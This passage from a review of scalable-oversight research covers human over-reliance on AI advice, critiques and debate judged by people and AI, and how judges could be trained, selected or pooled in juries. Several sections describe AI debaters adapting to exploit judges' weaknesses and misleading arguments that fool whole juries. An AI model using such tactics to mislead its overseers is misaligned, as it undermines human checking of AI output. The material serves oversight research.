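How much of its own opinion the AI includes in its help also matters. Jain and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, had people check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Their AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim, and gave a verdict with a level of confidence. On all 1,918 sentences, it was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority verdict of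 several people.

Jain and colleagues tested whether the fact-checker could still help people on those 280 sentences, where people did better than it did. The researchers showed different parts of its output to different groups of about 70 people each.

| What people saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No reliable change | No reliable change |
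| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% (no reliable change) |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Reliably worse |
| Verdict and confidence | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
| A case for each verdict, as in a debate | No reliable change | No reliable change |

In this experiment, over-reliance means that people do worse with help than without it on the items the AI gets wrong. The verdict caused over-reliance when it came with reasoning or a confidence level. The verdict alone lowered accuracy too little for the drop to be reliable. Only the search results with quotations reliably improved accuracy over all 280 sentences.

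A likely reason is that quotations help people notice relevant facts but leave the weighing to them. An AI can select a good quotation and draw the wrong conclusion from it, while a person who reads only the quotation may still draw the right one. People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, in which the facts had already been weighed, made better use of the AI when it was right but lost that gain when it was wrong.

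The debate prevented over-reliance but also removed the benefit. Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored the debate. If so, the benefit was lost at the second step, since both cases were on the screen but neither had any effect.

The quotations helped enough to matter for the whole system. When the AI decided the sentences it was confident about and a majority vote of people with quotations decided the rest, accuracy on the full set was 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone.

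#### When the raters had more practice

In a later round, people from the same pool were right on 82.7% of the full set without help, up from 75.1%. The quotations no longer made a reliable difference on the low-confidence sentences, and the full output, with verdicts and confidence, now made people less accurate overall.

This suggests that practice can improve people's own verdicts. As they improved, they had less to learn from the AI, but its opinion could still mislead them. Practice may not explain the whole improvement, however, because the researchers did not randomly assign anyone to practise, and weaker raters may have been more likely to leave the pool.

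### Fewer corrections where the AI is wrong

Over-reliance also appears in a much wider set of tasks than fact-checking. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports on 416 people who rated 3,957 items. The tasks included spotting deception by an AI, recognising unsafe plans, and answering questions about facts and different cultures. For each item, three people gave ratings without help, three with one kind of help, and three with another. The most common answer in each group counted as its verdict.

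One kind of help was a list of up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet, each with a short rationale. The other was a breakdown of the task by Gemini, which filled in the parts it was confident about, and people could edit those parts. Neither is a critique, but the list comes closer because it can give a person who favours a wrong answer reasons for a right one.

| Kind of help | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | Accuracy where the AI was right | Overall accuracy |
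|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers | 36.7% → 20.6% | 76% → 84% | 62.5% → 61.7% |
| Task broken into parts | 36.2% → 21.8% | 78% → 89% | 62.5% → 64.5% |

Overall accuracy moved by two points or less, but the groups made far fewer useful corrections. Without help, groups were right and Sonnet was wrong on about 500 items. With the candidate answers, this fell to about 280. The drop matters because a supervisor mainly needs people for the items that the AI gets wrong.

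The results look much like simple deference. If groups had adopted the AI's verdicts on a random 40% of items and kept their own on the rest, they would have been right on about 22% of items where the AI was wrong, 86 or 87% where it was right, and around 63% overall. Accuracy with each kind of help was within a few points of these figures. The same results could have come from people being convinced by the AI's reasons rather than deliberately copying its answers.

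When Sonnet's preferred candidate was wrong but another on the screen was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time in a set of tasks about AI deception and 16% of the time in a set about human values. They could not have been following a ranking, because the candidates appeared in random order without the AI's confidence. People probably went wrong in weighing the candidates, either because Sonnet's preferred answer had the more convincing rationale or because the qualities that led Sonnet to prefer it also appealed to them.

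Breaking the task into parts may have left people with too little to do. Gemini filled in 96% of the parts on the questions about cultures, so people mostly reviewed its answers instead of working out their own.

The help also made people more likely to approve plans, including unsafe ones. On detailed plans for unsafe actions, accuracy fell from 89.7% without help to 81.2% with the candidate answers and 84.9% with the breakdown, while accuracy on safe plans rose. Some of the training against misinformation made people more suspicious instead, so the direction of the change in response bias depends on the kind of help.

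Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational because they did not randomise people between the kinds of help in a way that would isolate its effect. If the people who received help had simply been less able, they should have done worse on the items the AI got right, but they did better. Those people could have been more inclined to trust AI, which would explain the results. The researchers also classified items by answers the AI gave in a separate run, so its advice may sometimes have been right on an item counted as one it got wrong.

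The effects also varied by task. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about bias, but the candidate answers lowered it by 26 points on one set of factual questions. The average effect is therefore a poor predictor of the effect on any particular task.

### Experts who had already made up their minds

Giving a verdict before seeing the AI's opinion may protect people from some of this. In *EduPanel*, twelve experts scored twelve teaching videos on ten aspects of quality, from 1 to 5. They then saw an AI's scores and reasons, said how much they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points.

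The experts caught 44% of the planted errors, with 10% false alarms, and they caught larger errors more often. They caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three, and 55% of those off by four. Even when the AI gave the lowest score instead of the highest, or the reverse, the experts raised no objection nearly half the time.

The experts rarely changed their own scores afterwards, revising 21% of them where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. An expert who had scored a video fairly was right to keep that score after seeing the AI give an absurd one, because the error was in the AI's score, not in the video. The experts' clearest failure was in noticing the errors, and their reluctance to revise limited the damage when they missed one.

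The same reluctance could waste good criticism. The AI pointed out that the narrator of a video about cell division had put DNA copying in the wrong phase, which anybody could check in a textbook. None of the twelve experts had noticed the error. They had all accepted the explanation as essentially correct, though one had said they didn't know enough biology to judge.

There is some sign that experts responded to particular comments. They made roughly 160 revisions to scores that the AI had got right, but these fell on only about 15 of 80 such scores, so about nine in ten experts must have revised each of those 15.

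Where the researchers had not changed the AI's scores, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's comments. But no group scored the videos twice without the AI, so some of the gain may come from reconsidering. The correct scores also came from a researcher who had read the AI's comments. The improvement was only 0.05 to 0.10 points when measured against the experts' original consensus.

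Shi and colleagues suggest testing the same order, in which people commit to a judgement before they see any advice. The videos are only weak evidence for it, because no experts saw the AI's scores first.

### When a single critique helps an AI judge

The most direct test of how critiques affect verdicts is a set of debates between a proposer and a critic that Elasky and colleagues ran with AI judges. In three of the five pairs of models, adding the critic raised the judge's macro-F1 score by 14 to 16 points over hearing only the proposer, though one of these gains fell to 7 points when the judge had simpler instructions. The judges in these three pairs accepted fewer wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones, so they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which a count of flaws cannot show. In the other two pairs, the critic made no reliable difference.

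Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. When the researchers removed the later speeches, the judges in the three successful pairs gave the same verdict 94 to 99% of the time. Similarly, Arnesen and colleagues had earlier found that debates with one speech per side helped AI judges about as much as debates with two.

Two examples in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) show where a critique succeeds or fails. One problem asked for a tree, a branching structure of n points, in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to a given number s. The proposed program rejected a request only if s was smaller than n. But the smallest possible total is 2n − 1, reached by attaching all the other points directly to the root. The root's subtree then has n points, and each of the other n − 1 subtrees has one.

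Without a critic, the judge worked through the examples that came with the problem and accepted the program. The critic then pointed out the true minimum total and gave the case n = 3, s = 3, which is impossible because the total must be at least 5. The judge derived the minimum for itself, traced the program on this case, and rejected it. The judge had checked the program before the critique too, but only on cases where it worked, so the critique helped by supplying one where it failed.

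In the second example, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when n = 0. The judge drew up a table of checks, wrote that the program handled n = 0 as a special case, and dismissed the objection with high confidence. The program had no such special case and would have printed the wrong number.

Elasky and colleagues also measured how often judges did their own checking before giving a correct verdict. In the three successful pairs, the rate was between 78% and 100% with or without a critic. In the two unsuccessful pairs, it fell when a critic was added, from 67–82% to 16–31% in one and from 61–67% to 25–53% in the other. The ranges cover versions with and without later speeches. The judges in the two unsuccessful pairs apparently summarised the critic's statement instead of testing it.

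The rates cover only correct verdicts, so they don't show whether judges also checked less when they were wrong. Checking less did not make these judges less accurate overall. The critics were about as good as the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, so copying a critic had little effect on the judges' accuracy. Copying a worse or dishonest critic could lower it a great deal.

These experiments show that a judge can see a true objection and still not be persuaded by it, but they don't show how often people make that mistake, because no people took part. People get tired and run out of time, which could make them more likely to accept a critic's word. But they can also run a program instead of imagining what it does, which would have settled the dispute about n = 0 in seconds. The closest evidence from people is about searching for flaws, not checking them: in the 2022 experiment,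 people listed only about half as many flaws of their own once they had a model's critiques.

Researchers could measure the loss at each step in people by giving them sound and flawed answers, with true objections to some and false ones to others. They would ask for a verdict before and after the critique, and record whether people noticed the objection and tried to test it. They could also tell whether people who reject a false objection do so because they checked it or because they reject most objections.

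## Can the judges of AI debates be trained, selected or combined to do better?

No published trial seems to have trained people to judge AI debates or critiques and then tested whether they judged new ones more accurately than untrained people. The nearest evidence comes from forecasters, business students and AI judges. Choosing good judges or letting several judges vote might help at least as much as training. A little direct evidence supports voting.

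### Mistakes that practice might correct

Michael and colleagues recorded what contributed to each mistake their judges made in debates between people, which was about 24 mistakes in 154 debates. The judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater in 38% of these cases, followed a false intuition in 29%, and misread the question in 17%. In a third of the mistakes, the judge stopped too early, either after a single round or immediately after changing sides, so neither debater could respond to the judge's final reasoning.

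If one more round had corrected all the mistakes of that last kind, accuracy would have risen from 84% to about 90%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because another round can also lead a judge to abandon a right answer. Achieving it wouldn't require training, since the software could prevent judges from ending a debate after one round or right after changing their minds. Training is more relevant to inattention and false intuitions, which such rules can't prevent.

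The judges had plenty of help with calibration. They saw the correct answer after each debate, a bar graph showed what they would score if they were right or wrong, and a leaderboard ranked them. They were still overconfident when they felt nearly certain, as verdicts given with at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time. Under the study's scoring rule, before the deduction for extra rounds, a judge who is right 88% of the time averages about −0.81 by always claiming 99% confidence and −0.53 by always claiming 88%.

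The judges may have had too little feedback to notice their overconfidence. With 154 debates and 19 participants, the average judge heard about eight. Even if a judge this overconfident were nearly certain of all eight verdicts, only about one would turn out to be wrong, which is easy to dismiss as bad luck. Feedback on dozens of debates might work better.

### Training that carried over to other decisions

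In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell take the psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project as a model for research on debate judges. Forecasters in the project got feedback when the events they had predicted did or did not happen. Some amateurs predicted world events better than their peers and many professionals, and stayed ahead for years. Brief training in probability also improved ordinary forecasters' accuracy, and the benefit was still there one to two years later. Irving and Askell hope researchers could find, train or assemble "superjudges" in the same way.

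The comparison with forecasters gives some reason to hope that training can improve judges' calibration, since debate judges also state probabilities. But AI debaters, unlike world events, can adapt by learning which misleading arguments still persuade a trained judge. Forecasters also eventually find out whether they were right, while judges may never find out on the questions that matter most for oversight.

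Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested whether people use debiasing training when nobody reminds them to. Business students in Paris played a video game as an amateur detective looking for a missing neighbour. The game teaches players to look for evidence against what they believe. In one exercise, a cake made with honey, margarine and brown flour has turned out well, and the player has to test whether the honey was responsible. The right test is to replace the honey and keep the other two ingredients. Players also got feedback on the biases they had shown in the game.

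In a regular class, the students then had to decide whether a racing team should enter a race on a cold day. Nobody told them that the case was related to the game. If engine failure was unlikely, racing was the better choice. One graph showed no obvious pattern in the temperatures at which engines had failed. Only students who compared it with a second graph, of races without failures, could see that the engine was almost certain to fail in the cold.

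Of the 182 students who had already played the game, 58.8% made the wrong choice, which was to race, compared with 72.2% of the 108 who had not played. The abstract describes trained students as 29% less likely to choose wrongly, but these percentages give a relative drop of 19%, or about 13 percentage points. The true difference could be anywhere from about 2 to 25 points.

The students picked their own training sessions, some of which happened to fall before the case and others after it, so they were not randomly assigned. The trained students also did slightly better on a test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers, though the game might have caused that. Sellier and colleagues therefore compared only students who had played within three days of the case, before or after, who should be more alike. The difference was larger among these 94 students, at 48% against 73%.

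A larger problem for judging accuracy is that withdrawing from the race was the only right answer, so training that just made students more cautious would have produced the same result. They did become slightly less confident in their decisions, by the equivalent of about 4 percentage points. A second version of the case, in which the engine was safe and racing was correct, would show whether they had become better at reading the evidence or just more reluctant to race.

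It is also unclear how long the effect lasts. Among students who had trained 43 to 52 days earlier, 63.2% chose to race, compared with 56.8% of those who had trained within 11 days. Only 57 students had trained that long before, so both this increase and their remaining 9-point difference from untrained students could be due to chance.

If the skill does transfer, it would help a debate judge, because someone who habitually asks what evidence would count against the answer they favour is less likely to stop just after switching answers.

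### Why experience is a poor substitute for feedback

Developers may not get better decisions by hiring people who already judge arguments for a living. The project *Models of Humans for Adjudicating AI Debate* cites research by Guthrie and colleagues (2007) that found even expert judges relied on intuitive reasoning that depends on context. Courtroom experience may not correct this, because judges rarely learn afterwards what really happened.

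Knowledge of a subject helps more clearly, but it has limits. Irving and Askell note some evidence that it reduces bias, but also that expertise often fails to carry over to other subjects and that expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts. They suggest that the ability to evaluate arguments might transfer better than knowledge, a hypothesis that would need testing.

The experts in *EduPanel* knew their subject but objected too rarely. They caught 44% of the wrong ratings and objected to 10% of the correct ones, so they would have been right 67% of the time if half of the ratings had been wrong. Telling them to object more readily could have raised this to 71%. With the same sensitivity but no bias for or against objecting, they would have caught about 71% of the wrong ratings and objected to 29% of the correct ones. To improve further, they would have to get better at telling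 good ratings from bad ones.

### Training an AI judge

AI judges can get far more feedback than people. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan et al., 2023) describes a scheme in which the judge may be a person, an AI system or both. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman reports that Anthropic trained an AI judge and AI debaters, all based on its model Claude 2. The debates were about stories hidden from the judge, with one long argument per side. The judge's accuracy rose from 73% to 78%, while the debaters gained about 100 Elo points in persuasiveness.

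That is a good result for debate, because the debater with the wrong answer was also becoming more persuasive. But it is hard to tell how much training the judge helped, because the debaters changed too. When Arnesen and colleagues trained only the debaters and kept their AI judge fixed, accuracy rose by 4 points. The two experiments differ in many ways, but a gain of about this size evidently does not require a better judge.

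Bowman thinks AI judges are probably a good proxy for people during training. In a plan he describes for human judges, they would get feedback on questions with known answers and could decline to decide when neither side made a compelling case. But he asks whether human judges have important blind spots that training cannot remove.

Those blind spots would matter a great deal in debate training. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) explain in *Research update* that this training usually updates the debaters but not the judge. A person who completes a course beforehand will therefore face debaters that keep adapting to whatever weaknesses the course left. To keep up, developers would have to collect the debates that fooled trained judges and use them to train judges further.

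### Choosing the best judges

If judges differ enough in ability, picking the best may improve accuracy more than training everyone. Suppose candidates' true accuracies average 75%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each candidate judges 20 debates with known answers. The top quarter would average about 92% on this test, but much of their lead would be luck. On new debates they would be right about 84% of the time, which is still 9 points better than the average candidate.

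It is uncertain whether people differ that much. The two best judges in the study by Michael and colleagues were right in all 36 debates they judged between them, but chance could explain some of the variation in that group. Researchers would need about 80 debates from each judge to tell one who is right 80% of the time from one who is right 90% of the time, with a 10% chance of error in either direction.

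This kind of test also requires known answers. Irving and Askell would like ways to identify good judges without them, such as comparing a judge's verdicts with those of other judges or of people who had more time. Khan and colleagues partly did this when they picked judges who agreed with one another. But people who share a mistake also agree, so selecting for agreement could keep them and reject the person who was right.

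### Letting several judges vote

Verdicts can be combined without knowing which judges are good. Carro and colleagues took 216 of the people who had read a debate on unfamiliar science and afterwards sorted them into 72 groups of three, each made up of people who had read the same debate. The groups never met as juries. The majority was right in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and in 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

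These are the largest gains in the experiment, but they overstate what voting adds. If each of three judges is right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, then

probability that the majority is right = 3p² − 2p³

This is higher than p when p is above 50% and lower when p is below it. The 324 people who answered the same question before and after a debate were individually right 48.5% of the time before and 58.6% after. For a majority, the formula gives 47.8% and 62.8%, so the majority gains more than a single judge partly because it starts lower. It is better to compare the two after the debate, when juries were right 62.5% of the time and single judges 58.6%. That 4-point advantage is about what the formula predicts, though with only 72 groups the jury's accuracy is uncertain by about 11 points either way.

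The evidence for weighting votes by confidence is weaker still. With weighting, 47 groups were right after the debate instead of 45, but weighting had also added two correct groups before the debate. Weighting lets one very confident judge outvote two hesitant ones, which helps only if confident people are more often right. They were in this experiment, but not in the detective debates. AISI lists confidence weighting as an open problem and suggests that researchers could instead give less weight to people whose confidence has been a poor guide to their accuracy in the past. That would again require questions with known answers.

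#### When judges make the same mistakes

A larger jury helps only if its members' mistakes are different enough. Suppose every judge has a 59% chance of being right in every debate, independently of the others. A majority vote of three judges would be right 63% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 about 97% of the time. But suppose instead that each judge has a 75% chance of being right in 60% of debates, and a 35% chance in the other 40% because of a misleading argument. Each judge would still be right 59% of the time on average, but a majority vote of three would be right 62% of the time and a majority vote of 101 only 60%, because the larger jury would get nearly all of the misleading debates wrong.

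An AI trained to win would look for arguments that mislead most people. Carro and colleagues cite Voudouris, Witte and Akata, who argue that juries could reduce judge hacking but that shared biases would undermine them. The debaters in Carro and colleagues' experiment argued for assigned answers and had not trained against the jury, so the experiment does not test this danger.

The same problem could arise from training. If three independent judges are each right 75% of the time, their majority vote would be right 84% of the time, which is better than a single judge trained to 80%. Training all three to 80% would raise the majority vote to 90%. But if the course taught them the same rule, and debaters found a case where the rule fails, all three might be wrong together. Juries may therefore do better if their members have different backgrounds or training.

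#### Discussion after the debate

Judges became more confident after discussing a debate, but their accuracy changed little. In the same experiment, 127 people gave their verdicts and then chatted online with a few other participants for 3 to 10 minutes. Six changed from a wrong verdict to a right one and seven changed the other way, so accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Another 105 people discussed the question with two AI models that took opposite sides. Nine changed from a wrong verdict to a right one and six changed the other way, and their average confidence rose from 71 to 76.

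Other research has found more benefit from discussion. AISI cites experiments by Navajas and colleagues in which discussion had an outsized effect on collective accuracy, and according to Carro and colleagues, one minute of discussion was enough. The results may differ because the people in these chats had all just read the same transcript, so they had little new to tell one another.

Experiments with panels of AI judges suggest that pressure to agree can make them less accurate. Carro and colleagues instructed AI judges to start with either a true or a false general belief about the topic. When three copies of one model had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels of three copies that did not have to agree, judges in the minority switched from a right verdict to a wrong one more often than the reverse. In panels of seven judges drawn from different models, discussion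 raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Those judges also played people of different backgrounds, so it is unclear whether the models or the roles caused the improvement. Carro and colleagues call all their results on groups preliminary.

### The missing trial

A trial could randomly assign people to three groups. One would practise judging debates with feedback, another would spend the same amount of time reading about the subjects debated, and the third would learn to criticise arguments by practising on both sound and flawed ones. Everyone would then judge items on subjects not covered in training.

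Half of the test could consist of single answers with an AI critique, to measure d′ and c. The critic would object to every answer, but half of the answers would be sound, so judges could not tell which were flawed just from the presence of an objection. The other half of the test would be debates, with judges giving a verdict before and after each. Irving and Askell add that, for a fair test, the wrong answers must be plausible, judges must be able to check some facts, and incidental cues, such as a liar taking longer to reply, must not reveal the answer.

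The debaters should vary in skill, and the strongest should have practised against people who had completed the training. Otherwise the training might seem to work only because no debater had yet adapted to it.

#### How many judges it would take

The number of verdicts needed in each group depends on the accuracy without training, p₁, and the accuracy with it, p₂:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

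The 1.96 corresponds to the usual threshold of p < 0.05, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. For a rise from 75% to 80%, the bracket is 0.1875 + 0.16 = 0.3475, and n is about 1,090.

This assumes that all the verdicts are independent, but verdicts by the same judge are correlated, because a good judge tends to be right repeatedly. If each judge gives m verdicts and this correlation is ρ, n has to be multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If judges' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points, as in the example about choosing judges, ρ is about 0.057. With 20 verdicts each, the multiplier is about 2.1.

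| Accuracy without and with training | Verdicts per group, one per judge | Judges per group, 20 verdicts each |
|---|---|---|
| 75% and 78% | 3,130 | 327 |
| 75% and 80% | 1,090 | 114 |
| 75% and 85% | 247 | 26 |

The experiments with people described so far were too small to detect a 5-point effect reliably. Carro and colleagues had 92 verdicts in their main debate group, and detecting an effect of that size would take more debates in each group than the 448 about COVID-19.

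Some of the most useful comparisons need more people. Testing whether training helps 5 points more against weak debaters than against strong ones would take about four times as many verdicts as testing the overall effect. Comparing all three groups with one another, using a stricter threshold to allow for the three tests, would raise the 1,090 to about 1,460. Researchers could avoid this second increase by naming one main comparison in advance, such as judging practice against no training.

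A retest after three months would show whether the benefit lasts. If 30% of participants dropped out by then, the trial would need to start with about 163 people per group to keep 114. The retest could also include a set of answers of which only one in ten is wrong. Telling participants this proportion would show whether people trained on an equal mix of right and wrong answers can adjust their threshold.

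A research institute could afford such a trial. With 114 judges in each of three groups, ten hours of training or reading, and five hours for each of two tests, the judges would work about 6,840 hours. At roughly £17 an hour, the rate Carro and colleagues paid people to read and judge a debate, their pay would total about £116,000 before any allowance for dropouts. Researchers could then group the same verdicts into juries at no extra cost, to compare three untrained judges with one trained judge and to see whether judges who took the same course make more of the same mistakes.
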